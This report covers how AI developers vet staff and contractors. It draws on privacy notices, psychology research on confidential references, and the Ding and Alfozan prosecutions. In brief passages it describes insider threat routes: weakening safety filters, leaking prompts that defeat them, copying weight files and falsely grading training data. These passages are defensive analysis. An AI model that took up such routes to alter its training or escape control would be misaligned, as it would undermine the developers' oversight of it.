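# Confidential reference checks and vetting of staff and contractors at AI developers

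## How people with access to advanced AI are checked

Vetting is how an organisation decides whether to trust a person with access, both before and after hiring them. At companies that build advanced AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, this may be access to an unreleased model, to the controls that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, or to the model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and they are stored in files, so anyone who copies those files has the model.

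In a background check, the employer or, more often, an outside agency compares a candidate's claims about identity, jobs, degrees and criminal history with the records. In a reference check, the employer asks people who have worked with the candidate, known as referees, for facts about the candidate and their judgement of them. A reference is confidential if the referee gives it on the understanding that the candidate will not see it or will not learn who gave it. An employer may also phone someone the candidate did not name, and what that person says is called a back-channel reference.

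Checks on staff and contractors are meant to reduce insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm, whether intentionally or carelessly. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper that applies the methods of personnel security to AI, define an insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". They think the insiders who can do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outsider, such as a hostile state. They adopt a common model that divides trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. A passport is not evidence of any of these, and a degree certificate is evidence only of competence. Former colleagues may know something about all four, so there is good reason to ask them. But it is unclear whether asking them works, because, as Martin and Mercer concede, there is only limited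 evidence for many established practices in personnel security.

### Who can reach what

The damage a person could do depends on what their account or key card gives them access to. Permissions differ between companies, so some of this is inferred from the nature of the jobs. Researchers who train models need the code and often the weights, and could copy either. They also take their knowledge of the training methods to their next employer. Infrastructure engineers run the machines that models train on, and their administrative rights may let them copy a large file and then erase the log of the copying. Security staff grant those rights and monitor the alarms, so a disloyal one could help somebody else get in. Safety staff build the filters and tests meant to keep dangerous capabilities from the public, and could secretly weaken a filter or disclose the prompts that defeat it.

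People outside the regular staff can also influence models or learn confidential information. Data contractors write and grade the examples from which a model learns how to answer. Even without access to the weights, they could alter the model's behaviour by giving false grades, and their tasks reveal what the company is working on. Martin and Mercer observe that many technology companies leave this work to poorly paid gig workers whose ethical values are largely unknown. Outside evaluators invited to test a model before release learn early what it can do and where it fails. Cleaners have no login, but they can see whiteboards after everyone has gone home. OpenAI tells its staff to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal for an October 2026 article that Mint republished.

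Insiders' access also typically grows beyond what their role gave them, Martin and Mercer note. A check that suited a person's first job may therefore be too light for their third. Some security standards address this by setting tiers of access, each with its own level of vetting.

### The steps of a check

Most of what developers have made public about their checks is in privacy notices, where a company tells applicants and staff what personal data it collects. A notice lists what the company may do, so it is weaker evidence of what happens to any particular candidate.

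A check begins with a passport, visa or other government document, which the company uses to confirm the candidate's identity and right to work in the country. Under Anthropic's *Employment Privacy Policy* (2025), which applies to employees and contractors in the United States, an applicant who withholds such information might not get a contract. Employees who need the data can see it, including those in recruiting, human resources, legal and IT. Candidates know what the company holds because they supplied the documents themselves.

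The developer then searches the candidate's records, often through an outside agency. HireRight, one such agency, says in its *Privacy Notice* that it acts on its client's instructions and that the client decides what data it collects. The developer therefore sets the scope of the search, even if the candidate deals only with the agency. After deciding to hire someone but before making a formal offer, Anthropic may search lists of sanctioned individuals and of politically exposed persons (people who hold or are close to public office) and, for some roles, criminal records. Under Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice (UK, EU and CH)* (2025), the company receives the result of the criminal check only as a pass or a fail, which keeps the details of an old conviction from the hiring manager.

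Other developers use different sources. OpenAI's *Global Privacy Notice for Employees, Applicants and Candidates* (2023) includes a credit check where the law permits one. The notice is three years old, but a copy of an OpenAI job advertisement from March 2026 still links to it. The *Privacy Notice to California Employees and Contractors* (2024) from Elon Musk's xAI lists consumer reporting agencies and social-media profiles among the company's sources. Meta can use data that its competitors mostly lack. Under its *Australia Candidate Privacy Statement*, last revised in December 2021, it may match an application to the candidate's Facebook account and look at the "activities and connections" there. Candidates can learn from the statement that Meta may do this, but not what it found.

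The employer then turns to the referees whom the candidate has named. Companies describe the purpose of these checks differently. Anthropic may contact professional and academic referees to confirm what the candidate has said about jobs and qualifications, which sounds like a check of dates and titles, but in Europe it also obtains the content of any reference. OpenAI's *U.S. and Canada Privacy Policy for Employees, Applicants, Contractors, and Guests* (2023) lists references as a source of information on a person's past performance or conduct. xAI's *Recruitment Privacy Notice* defines personal data to include opinions about the candidate as well as facts. Candidates know who the referees are, since Anthropic and Google make applicants responsible for getting their referees' consent, but they usually don't know what the referees said.

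Back-channel calls are harder to document because employers have little reason to announce them. Google is an exception. Under its *Applicant and Candidate Privacy Policy*, Google may ask a current employee for feedback on an applicant if the employee attended the same university, or worked for the same employer at the same time. The policy covers Google's subsidiaries and affiliates, which is broad enough to include its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Applicants can learn from the policy that Google may do this, but not whether it did or whom it asked. Anthropic keeps comments on an application by "interviewers or other employees", which could include remarks from a candidate's former colleague. It is unclear whether Anthropic seeks such remarks. AI research is a small field in which people change employers often, so a developer will often employ someone who has worked with an applicant.

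At Meta, hiring managers or human resources staff make the final hiring decision, according to Meta's *Notice Regarding Automated Employment Decision Tools in New York City*. At xAI, managers, recruiters, administrators and human resources staff see the applicant's data. By this stage, the file may contain interview notes, results from an agency and comments from several people who know the candidate, while the candidate sees an offer or a refusal. In its European notice, Anthropic promises to tell applicants about screening information that could affect the offer, let them respond and take the response into account, but only "if required by applicable law", so candidates have to know the law to know whether the promise applies to them. None of these notices, in their recruitment passages, sets a rule for how much an unproved doubt should count.

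An outside company, rather than the AI developer, may vet contractors. OpenAI uses staffing agencies that may collect personal information on its behalf. Anthropic warns workers who come through an agency that the agency is also responsible for their data and may use it differently. When people grade training data through a supplier, the supplier may well be the only company that spoke to their referees.

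Once someone starts work, the company can also check them using records from its own computers. Anthropic may, as the law permits, monitor everything anyone creates, sends, downloads or stores on its systems. OpenAI lists camera footage, building and system logins, keystrokes, downloads and print records. It says it does not generally open such data routinely but can do so when it investigates a possible breach of its policies. Staff can learn from their company's notice that monitoring is possible, but not when someone opens their own log.

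There is a strong case for this last step, because even a frank reference describes only the person a former colleague used to know. Martin and Mercer report that most known insiders became active only after they had joined, and that people who join with hostile plans already made are less common, though infiltrators who were never caught are not counted. Aviv Nahum made a similar point in the article that Mint carried, saying that the traditional approach verifies identity and then trusts what the person does, and so can miss a threat that develops later. His company sells tools for detecting insider risk, but the case histories support his point.

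### Secrecy, candour and fairness

Whenever an employer collects opinions about a candidate, secrecy, candour and fairness conflict. Secrecy protects the inquiry and the person giving the opinion, candour makes the opinion useful, and fairness requires that the candidate can respond to it.

Suppose a developer wants to hire an engineer for the team that stores its model weights, and calls her former manager. He doubts her honesty and believes she copied a folder of code to a private drive in her last month at the company. He did not see her do it but heard about it from a colleague, and the company never looked into it.

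If the manager expects the engineer to read his reference, he has good reason to say little, because she might sue him or they might end up on the same team in two years. He confirms her dates of employment and wishes her well, and the developer cannot tell whether he approves of her or is only being polite. If the developer promises him secrecy, he may mention the folder she kept. The developer then has a secondhand allegation that the engineer could perhaps answer in a minute, since the folder held her own open-source work and her employer had agreed in writing that she could keep it. But nobody asks her, because only two or three people knew about the folder and the question would reveal who had talked. She receives a standard rejection, and the next developer she applies to calls the same manager.

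Secrecy can also protect evidence in this example. If she took the code for a rival or a foreign government, asking her about it would warn her, and she could delete the copy before anyone examined the drive. An employer with a serious suspicion therefore has a reason to stay silent apart from the manager's comfort.

Telling a candidate what her former manager alleged without naming him works badly in the cases that matter most. She cannot rebut a charge as vague as "concerns about your handling of files", but if it names the folder and the month, she can easily work out who made it. A developer could instead look for evidence that does not depend on the manager, such as the former employer's download logs or a second referee who has never met him. That takes time, and the former employer is often a competitor. According to the article in Mint, OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over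 claims that poached employees took confidential files with them, and xAI has made a similar claim in a suit against an engineer who left for OpenAI. A manager at a company in such a dispute may have his own motives for accusing a former employee.

An invented example shows why a doubt the candidate has not answered is weak evidence, even when the referee is sincere. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidates are dishonest, and referees who speak in confidence voice doubts about half of the dishonest candidates and, mistakenly, one in twenty of the honest ones. The developer hears roughly 55 doubts, of which 5 are right. If the references are not confidential and referees hold back four in every five doubts, the developer hears roughly 11, of which 1 is right. The proportion of correct doubts is still about one in eleven, but nine dishonest candidates get through instead of five. On these assumptions,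 confidentiality lets the developer hear more doubts but does not make them more reliable. To make them more reliable, someone has to test the allegations, and the candidate is often the person best placed to help.

The assumptions could be wrong in either direction. If references are open, referees may leave out only their weakest suspicions, which would make the remaining ones more reliable. Confidential references may also include grudges that referees would have left out of open ones. A developer might fairly reply that the theft of one set of weights would harm it more than turning away fifty engineers. That is the best argument for acting on unproved doubts, though the fifty engineers would suffer for it. The argument is also weaker than it looks, because refusal is rarely the only option. The developer could hire the engineer into a team that has no access to the weights and review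 the decision in a year.

### Tighter screening since 2024

Job advertisements also show what vetting work companies want done. In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for a manager to lead its work on insider risk, and tied the post to a commitment it had made to the White House. The manager would analyse and investigate anomalous activity and liaise with the legal and human resources departments. Another OpenAI post from that year, *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, was closer to vetting in the ordinary sense. The investigator would run due diligence checks on individuals, using social media, public records and other open sources, with foreign intelligence services in mind.

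Anthropic has built a similar function. Its summer 2026 advertisement for an *Insider Risk Investigator* lists duties that include work with technical alerts and system logs, as well as "sensitive interviews of employees or other involved parties". An investigator who asks one employee about another is collecting the same kind of opinion as a recruiter who telephones a referee, and faces the same problem of what to tell the person under discussion. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* and a similar Anthropic advertisement show that both companies also recruit specialists to handle security clearances for staff on classified government work. The government decides whether to grant a clearance, and only staff whose work requires one are covered.

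Public evidence of changes in how strictly the companies screen comes mostly from press reports with unnamed sources. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported that Google and OpenAI, among others, had begun to screen employees and recruits more tightly, out of fear that foreign governments would use compromised workers to reach their data. The PYMNTS article *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* relayed the story, including a concern about rising xenophobia in an industry with many skilled workers of Asian ancestry. That concern applies directly to confidential references, because a referee who has "a feeling" about a colleague's loyalty may be reporting a fact or a prejudice, and a candidate who never hears the remark cannot show which it is.

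A year later the same newspaper reported stricter vetting at OpenAI, again citing unnamed people, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI had also started to develop projects in "tents", so that only people admitted to a project could see its code or discuss it. One source complained that "you either had everything or nothing". Tents let the company rely less on vetting, since a person it has misjudged can leak only what is inside their own tent. The report also listed fingerprint scans for sensitive laboratories among the new measures, although OpenAI had already disclosed fingerprint and handprint scans for entry to its office in February 2023. Neither PYMNTS nor SiliconANGLE explains whether the extra vetting involved more calls to referees, more searches of records or simply more questions.

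Google, Meta and xAI describe a general recruitment process in the notices discussed above, without specifying whether someone who will handle model weights faces a stricter check than someone who will sell advertising. Anthropic varies its screening by role but does not name the roles. None of the five companies states in these documents how many candidates it has refused because of a reference.

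More is known about what the companies teach their staff. The October 2026 article in Mint appeared after federal authorities had charged an OpenAI employee over a recording device in a conference room, but the training it describes began earlier. In one scenario, a spy with a child repeatedly turns up at a San Francisco playground, befriends an OpenAI employee and asks about work. Trainers warn about people who offer money, eavesdrop in cafés or attempt seduction. They tell staff to leave clothing with the company's logo at the office and to use laptop privacy screens on public transport. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings. The newspaper did not name its sources for these details either. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company has a security team with experience in physical security, insider risk and information security.

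## Experiments on whether confidentiality makes referees candid

The clearest evidence on whether referees speak more freely in confidence comes from American universities, where a change in the law meant that students could read some letters of recommendation but not others. In 1974 Congress passed the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), whose student-records rules are also known as the Buckley Amendment, after their sponsor, Senator James Buckley. The Harvard Crimson explained in *Not All the Files Are Open* that students now had a right, for the first time, to see their files and challenge anything they thought inaccurate. The files included letters whose writers had expected only admissions staff to read them. TIME reported in *Open Sesame Street* that Buckley and Senator Claiborne Pell then proposed to keep letters already on file private, but future referees would have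 to write knowing that students might read their letters. Harvard locked its teachers' recommendations in the admissions office, apart from the file students could open. One of Buckley's aides said it was "up for dispute" whether the law allowed this.

Students can give up the right to read a letter by signing a waiver. At Yale, students give the instructor either a confidential form or one open to their inspection, and they usually choose the confidential one. A possible reason, based on advice in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Letters of Rec*, is that an admissions committee may conclude from a waiver that the student has nothing to hide or is confident of having chosen good referees. A student who keeps the right to read the letter gets some reassurance that it will not contain errors or unfair remarks.

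Psychologists could now compare letters that served the same purpose but differed in who could read them. A direct comparison could mislead, however, because students chose whether their letters would be confidential. A student sure of high praise loses little by giving up the right to read a letter, so the confidential letters may describe better students. Psychologists had to design experiments that avoided this problem. They also had to test whether readers trust confidential letters more separately from whether writers are franker in them, since either could happen without the other.

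### How readers treat a confidential letter

Pajo (1996), in *Reference Reports*, a doctoral thesis at Massey University in New Zealand, reviewed the studies of both effects. In the first, from 1976, Shaffer, Mays and Etheridge asked people to act as employers. The researchers varied the applicant's competence, the enthusiasm of the letter and whether the applicant had chosen a confidential or an open file. They had invented the applicants, so those with confidential files were no better than the others. The mock employers still preferred them at every level of competence and however warm the letter was, even when other information had already shown that the applicant was competent. They also found these applicants somewhat more socially attractive and more appealing as supervisors, qualities that have little to do with whether a letter is confidential.

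Shaffer and Tomarelli looked for the same preference in real decisions. In 1981 they examined the records of 253 applicants for graduate study in psychology at one university. Admissions officers favoured applicants with confidential letters, at each level of academic competence and in all four doctoral programmes. This result is harder to interpret because real applicants decided for themselves whether to sign. Those who expected glowing letters may have signed more often, and the officers may have responded to the praise rather than the confidentiality. The mock hiring study found the same preference and rules out that explanation, at least for the mock employers.

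### How writers change what they say

In 1984, Ceci and Peters tested reference writers by recruiting students to ask their faculty advisers for three recommendations over three consecutive months, supposedly for three different universities. The forms were identical except for the university's name and a marking showing whether the student could see the answers. Two of the three forms had the same marking and the third had the opposite one. Half the students began with a confidential form and half with an open one.

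On most of the ten rating scales, advisers gave the same student lower marks when they believed the form was confidential. When both forms had the same marking, an adviser's ratings did not differ significantly between them, so the drop was not just advisers changing their minds from one month to the next. Because each student was rated under both conditions, the drop also can't be explained by differences between students who choose confidential letters and those who choose open ones. Penn State's *Recommendation Letters and the Law* likewise reports that, in the wider research, confidential letters contain less favourable comments than open ones.

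Less favourable letters are not necessarily more accurate, since confidential letters may also contain grudges. To test accuracy, researchers would have to follow the students and see which set of ratings better matched how they did. According to Pajo, none of the three studies did this. Ceci and Peters also did not ask about anything as serious as theft. Their result supports the idea that a manager will hold back some doubts if the candidate can read the reference, but it cannot be used to estimate how many.

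If writers do rate people lower in confidence, readers have some reason to give more weight to praise in a confidential letter. Shaffer's mock employers went further and thought better of the applicant as well as the letter. A student who uses a legal right to read a letter may therefore be judged less favourably, even if the letter is excellent. The same could happen to job candidates who ask an employer what their referees said, although the experiments used mock files and university applications and did not test this.

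### How well references predict performance

Candid references help employers only if referees know something useful about the candidate. Personnel psychologists test this by comparing references with the later job performance of the people hired. They report the result as predictive validity, a correlation in which 0 means that references bear no relation to later performance and 1 means that they predict it perfectly.

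Pajo reports that Reilly and Chao averaged the results of seven studies in 1982 and found that references correlated 0.18 with performance ratings and 0.08 with turnover, low enough for them to advise employers against reference checks in general. Hunter and Hunter's 1984 review, which Pajo also reports, put the correlation with supervisors' ratings at 0.26 after statistical corrections. Pajo's own meta-analysis pooled 125 correlations from eight studies and produced 0.15 before the main corrections and 0.32 after them. The recruitment writer John Sullivan cites a corrected figure of 0.29, which he calls "staggeringly low", from a 2005 study by Aamodt and Williams.

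The corrections account for much of the spread. Supervisors' ratings are imperfect measures of how well someone works, which lowers the correlation. Researchers can also follow only the people who were hired. If employers rejected everyone with a poor reference, the people left in the study have similar references, which lowers the correlation further. Both corrections are reasonable in principle, but the second requires knowing how much the original applicants' references varied. The studies seldom reported this, so Pajo used assumed values from earlier research. Personnel psychologists have since concluded that such corrections were often too large for other hiring methods. For references, the uncorrected 0.15 is probably too low and the corrected 0.32 may well be too high.

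Suppose references and later performance both follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.26. An employer who picks two candidates at random and hires the one with the better references will then hire the better performer about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.15, the figure is about 55%.

Employers often use references instead to remove the worst candidates at the end. Suppose a company rejects the tenth of its candidates with the poorest references, and the correlation is again 0.26. Of every 100 people it rejects, about 20 would have been among the worst tenth of performers, twice as many as expected by chance. But about 32 would have performed better than the average candidate. A company that hires thousands of people benefits somewhat from this rule, but a poor reference is weak evidence about any one person.

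Pajo also sorted the results by how tightly the form controlled the referee's answer. "Highly structured" forms used several job-related questions and some way to counter excessive praise. "Structured" forms combined several ratings but had no way to counter such praise. "Semi-structured" forms mostly rated a single relevant quality, and "unstructured" ones included free comments and overall impressions. The last column below gives the result of the two-candidate calculation for his uncorrected and corrected figures.

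| Type of reference | Uncorrected correlation | Corrected correlation | Better performer chosen, out of 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly structured | 0.21 | 0.41 | 57 to 63 |
| Structured | 0.17 | 0.35 | 55 to 61 |
| Semi-structured | 0.16 | 0.34 | 55 to 61 |
| Unstructured | 0.11 | 0.24 | 54 to 58 |

Highly structured forms rank above unstructured ones, but most of their advantage comes from studies that predicted performance in training. In those studies the uncorrected correlation was 0.23 for highly structured forms and 0.07 for unstructured ones. For ratings of job performance the figures were 0.17 and 0.14, so an employer who wants to predict job performance has less to gain from a more structured form than the table suggests.

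These findings rest on a small and old body of research. The newest study in Pajo's analysis dates from 1982, and many of the correlations come from the armed forces. Hunter and Hunter worked mainly from studies that Reilly and Chao had already reviewed, so the reviews are not independent evidence. QIC-WD's *Reference Checks* (2020), an evidence summary for American child welfare agencies, still cites the 1984 figure for a moderate link between references and performance. It then tells agencies that the checks "lead to higher performance among new hires", which a correlation alone cannot establish.

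Evidence from a setting closer to AI research is more encouraging. *Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* covers doctoral students at the University of North Carolina, including 251 who were rated by three recommenders, typically former research supervisors. Students who later published several papers as first author had received stronger ratings than those who published none. A supervisor who has watched someone do research may judge that person's work better than the average referee judges performance in the average job. However, the comparison covers only students the programme admitted, and it measures productivity by counting papers.

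### Why references predict so little

Candidates usually choose their own referees, and they pick people who will praise them. Referees know what candidates expect and may not want to spoil their chances. Some also worry that a negative comment will bring a lawsuit. As a result, referees tend to rate nearly everybody highly, a tendency called leniency, which leaves the employer with little to tell one candidate from another. *Letters of Recommendation* (1991), a review of 150 letters, lists inflation, redundancy and the absence of any guidelines or standards among the letters' problems.

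Referees may express reservations through what they choose to praise. In 1962 Peres and Garcia extracted 170 adjectives from 625 reference letters for engineers who had applied to a large nuclear research laboratory. They then asked 100 technical supervisors how well each adjective described their best engineer, and another 100 how well it described their worst. Words for mental agility distinguished the best engineers from the worst most clearly, while words for being cooperative and considerate did so least. Peres and Garcia suspected that referees who did not think an applicant was qualified would often resort to calling them a nice person.

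A reader has to know the code to understand such a letter. American medical schools have a formal version, in which a graduating student's evaluation may end with an adjective that stands for the student's position in the class. *Impact of the final adjective in the Medical Student Performance Evaluation* describes a test in which faculty members read mock letters from schools that used the adjectives differently. Most were misled, even though they had plenty of time and only four letters to read. A recruiter who hears that an engineer is "solid" from one manager and "fantastic" from another faces the same problem, with no key to what either manager means.

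Referees also often disagree. In the early 1950s, Mosel and Goheen collected 2,500 questionnaires on 904 applicants for nine kinds of civil service job. When they compared different referees' answers about the same applicant, four-fifths of the correlations were below 0.40. In a later analysis of 116 government printers, supervisors' ratings had a correlation of −0.12 with those of acquaintances, so the two groups, if anything, slightly contradicted each other. Some disagreement is harmless, because a supervisor and a friend see different sides of a person, but Baxter and colleagues found little agreement even between academic referees writing about the same student. Letters by the same referee about different students were more alike than letters by different referees about the same student.

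The referee who has known a candidate longest may not give a developer the most useful reference. Baxter and colleagues found that the longer referees had known students, the less their letters distinguished one student from another. This result is not firm, because the judges who scored the letters agreed only moderately. A possible reason for it is that referees are lenient towards people they like. In Pajo's experiment on ratings of a teacher, people who liked the teacher rated more leniently than people who were neutral or hostile.

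The referee's working relationship with the candidate seems to matter more than confidentiality. In 1968 Browning compared 2,221 ratings of newly hired teachers with the judgement of their school principals at the end of the first year. Ratings by a previous supervisor had a correlation of 0.23 with that judgement, which is modest but was the highest of eleven types of referee. Ratings by professors who had taught them teaching practice had a negligible correlation. These results give some support to employers who insist on speaking to a former manager and to back-channel calls to people who supervised the candidate, but not to calls to somebody who merely attended the same university.

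### Bias against groups of candidates

Unlike random error, bias puts the same people at a disadvantage every time. Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018), in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, examined 624 real letters for 174 men and women who had applied for eight posts as assistant professor. They counted "doubt raisers", phrases such as hedges and faint praise that make a reader less sure of the applicant, and found more of them in letters about women. They then asked 305 university professors to evaluate letters. Some kinds of doubt raiser lowered the professors' opinion of men and women alike. Women could therefore lose out even if readers were unbiased, because the difference was already in the letters.

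An older experiment fits this account. In 1978 Kryger and Shikiar sent letters to 128 male personnel managers, varying the applicant's sex. They expected the managers to favour men, but found them more inclined to interview the women. This suggests that an employer who trains only its recruiters may miss much of the problem, though one experiment from the 1970s cannot show that readers are fair.

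Candidates also differ in whom they can ask. *Qualitative Information in Undergraduate Admissions* (2022) says that disadvantaged students may not know anyone who can write the kind of strong letter that admissions offices look for. An AI researcher from a little-known university could be in the same position when competing with someone whose supervisor is a friend of the hiring manager. The group a referee compares the candidate with also matters. At Harvard, letters from school counsellors received lower ratings than letters from teachers. *Letters of Recommendation by High School Counselors in Selective College Admissions* suggests that this may be because counsellors compare a student with a larger group.

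None of these studies tested suspicions about nationality, which are the main worry when companies screen for foreign espionage. Secret remarks about loyalty would also be harder to study than letters to universities, because they would be harder to obtain.

### Better questions and more referees

One remedy for leniency is a forced-choice form, which makes the referee pick between two statements that sound equally favourable, only one of which predicts success in the job. Carron and Nash built a form of 24 such pairs for clerical workers and sent it to former employers. Scores on the form had a correlation of 0.21 with performance after four months. By adding decision rules and then keeping only the twelve best pairs, they raised the correlation to 0.56 for part of the group. The whole study had only 94 participants, so it would need to be repeated before an employer relied on the higher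 figure.

Forced-choice forms might reduce the need for secrecy, because a referee who has to choose between "learns quickly" and "checks every detail" insults nobody, even if the candidate reads the answer. But Pajo notes that none of the researchers who used these forms for references reported whether the forms reduced leniency. The forms are also expensive to develop, and some people dislike filling them in. When the US army tried them for appraisals, raters objected so strongly that it had to abandon them.

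A simpler alternative is a rating scale with more favourable labels than unfavourable ones. The North Carolina form let recommenders call an applicant exceptional, outstanding, very good, above average or below average, so four of the five labels were favourable. In his experiment, Pajo found that scales of this kind reduced leniency compared with free-form ratings and balanced scales. Telling participants that they were writing a reference rather than appraising performance made no significant difference. But the participants were rating a teacher described on paper, so they didn't risk offending a colleague.

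Most employers prefer to telephone, hoping that a former manager will be more honest in conversation or will give something away through a hesitation or tone of voice. A call can be structured too. The Government of Canada's *Tips for the Reference Checker* advises checkers to ask the same questions about each applicant, take notes close to word for word, and ask the referee to describe incidents rather than give opinions. In the earlier example of the engineer and the copied folder, asking for an incident would have revealed that her manager had not seen her copy anything. *Reference Checking*, a guide from the US government's personnel office (OPM), puts a structured call at about 20 minutes and recommends at least three contacts, or roughly an hour for each finalist. It refers readers to a 2004 study by Taylor, Pajo and two colleagues on the validity of a structured telephone procedure.

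Knouse found in 1983 that personnel managers were more willing to hire someone whose letter included specific examples, and that an unfavourable remark did less damage when examples accompanied it. Responding this way is sensible if the examples are true, but it may also give a fluent referee with a good story more influence than a careful one who has none.

Asking more people helps in a different way, because their individual errors partly cancel out. Suppose one referee's rating has a correlation of 0.15 with performance, and any two referees' ratings have a correlation of 0.30 with each other. If k referees contribute equally, the correlation between their average rating and performance is:

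0.15 × √(k ÷ (1 + 0.30 × (k − 1)))

With three referees this comes to about 0.21, and with five to about 0.23. Each additional referee adds less than the one before. Averaging also does not remove errors the referees share. Five friends of the candidate will all be lenient, and five former colleagues who heard the same rumour do not provide independent evidence.

Hedricks, Robie and Oswald (2013), in *Web‐based Multisource Reference Checking*, tested a system that collects ratings from several referees online. Reliability, including agreement between referees, was acceptable. The ratings predicted involuntary turnover (the employer ending the job) but not resignations. Overall scores showed no practically significant differences between demographic groups. This is more encouraging than the research on free-form letters, although similar average scores do not prove that the ratings are equally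 accurate for every group.

Systems like this combine structure with some secrecy. In a report on online checks, SHRM, the American society for human resource managers, said the form's anonymity protects the organisation that provides the reference. One vendor, SkillSurvey, claimed that 90 percent of referees completed its survey. An employer could in principle show the candidate a pooled score without revealing who gave which answer. But a pooled score would not help a candidate who needs to answer a specific allegation, and with only two or three referees, the candidate might still work out who said what.

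The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate* (2024) recommends using structured references as a final step, alongside better-established selection methods. This fits the correlations, which justify giving references some weight but not letting them decide a case alone.

### Theft and sabotage

The people in these studies were teachers, clerks, naval cadets, civil servants and students. Researchers compared their references with supervisors' ratings, training results and turnover, but did not measure theft of files or sabotage of systems. A low rating might reflect slow work or frequent absence, which don't indicate spying. An employee who copies model weights for a competitor may be excellent at the job, and an infiltrator has good reason to perform well.

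Dismissal is the outcome closest to what a security team wants to predict, because misconduct is one cause of it. Bartlett and Goldstein studied telephone references for support staff at a large technical organisation in 1976 and found a correlation of 0.27 with involuntary termination, but only 0.07 with all departures together. Because of how they had to code the data, the first correlation could not exceed 0.38, so it is stronger than it looks. But employers also dismiss people for poor work, and misconduct leads to dismissal only if somebody notices it.

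When Sleight and Bell asked 148 employers in 1954 what they wanted to read in a reference, honesty and loyalty were among the traits they named most often. Mosel and Goheen found that, among skilled government workers, ratings of character and reputation predicted performance slightly better than ratings of occupational ability did, but performance was measured by a supervisor's opinion of the person's work. To learn whether a referee's doubt about honesty predicts theft, researchers would need many such doubts and enough thefts to compare them with, but theft of this kind is rare.

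## Two employees prosecuted at Google and OpenAI

Two prosecutions of AI company employees have produced detailed chronologies that can be used to examine what a former manager or a records agency could have told the employer before it made an offer. At Google, Linwei Ding copied confidential files for almost a year, and a jury convicted him. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI employee, of hiding a recorder in a conference room. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has not begun.

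Most of what prosecutors have described in these two cases arose after the employees were hired, so checks at hiring could not have revealed it. Later signals have to come from the company's logs, staff declarations or colleagues' reports. However, one fact about Alfozan was public five months before OpenAI hired him.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding came to the United States in 2010 to take a master's degree, worked for several Silicon Valley companies and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding* reports that the job gave him access to confidential information about Google's supercomputing data centres. The original indictment alleged that he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. A second indictment, in February 2025, put the total at more than 1,000 files. They covered Google's AI chips, the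 software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card.

San Jose Inside's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence about the engineer's outside work. Around June 2022, within weeks of the first upload, he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young company in China. By early 2023 he had founded his own company there and was running it. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

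Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors also said that while he was in China promoting his own firm, Zhisuan, an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look like he was at the office. In late 2023 he applied to a Chinese government-backed programme that recruits technical talent.

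A grand jury indicted Ding in March 2024. On 29 January 2026, a trial jury convicted him on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out those seven counts on 20 August because he found the evidence on that point too weak for any rational jury to convict. Reuters covered the ruling in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

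The seven trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge considered too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort". Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, Hess (2026) reported in October that the United States had sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him.

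The last column of this table is inference about which checks might have worked.

| Signal | When it arose | Who knew | Check that might have surfaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree and earlier jobs | Before hiring in 2019 | University, former employers | Reference or records search, though neither had any known wrongdoing to find |
| Uploads to a personal cloud account | May 2022 to spring 2023 | Ding | Access and upload logs |
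| Talks about a post at a Chinese company | Around June 2022 | That company | Outside-employment declaration, if truthful |
| Founding and running Zhisuan | By early 2023 | Investors and business partners | Declaration, or a repeat records search that covered Chinese companies |
| Intern's use of his badge | 2023 | The intern, perhaps teammates | Colleague's report, or comparison of badge and login records |
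| Application to a talent programme | Late 2023 | Programme officials | Declaration, if truthful |

Everything in the table that might have worried a security team happened about three years or more after Google hired him. If Google had called a former manager in 2019, that manager could have described only his work and honesty up to then. Asking about outside companies would not have helped either, because he had not yet joined or founded the two in the case.

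Someone who hides a company will probably also lie about it on a declaration form. The form could still be useful. If Google had later learned of Zhisuan from an investor or a business register, a false declaration would have given Google a clear reason to suspend Ding's access without first proving theft.

Badge records alone would have shown Ding in the office on days when he was in China. A security team that compared them with his login locations, or asked his manager whether anyone had seen him that week, might have noticed the mismatch. The intern knew about the badge but may not have realized it was important.

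### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, had the kind of record that reference and degree checks tend to confirm. According to *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026), he graduated from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2016 and worked at Meta for five years. He then joined a start-up that had been through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley accelerator. OpenAI hired him as an engineer in July 2025.

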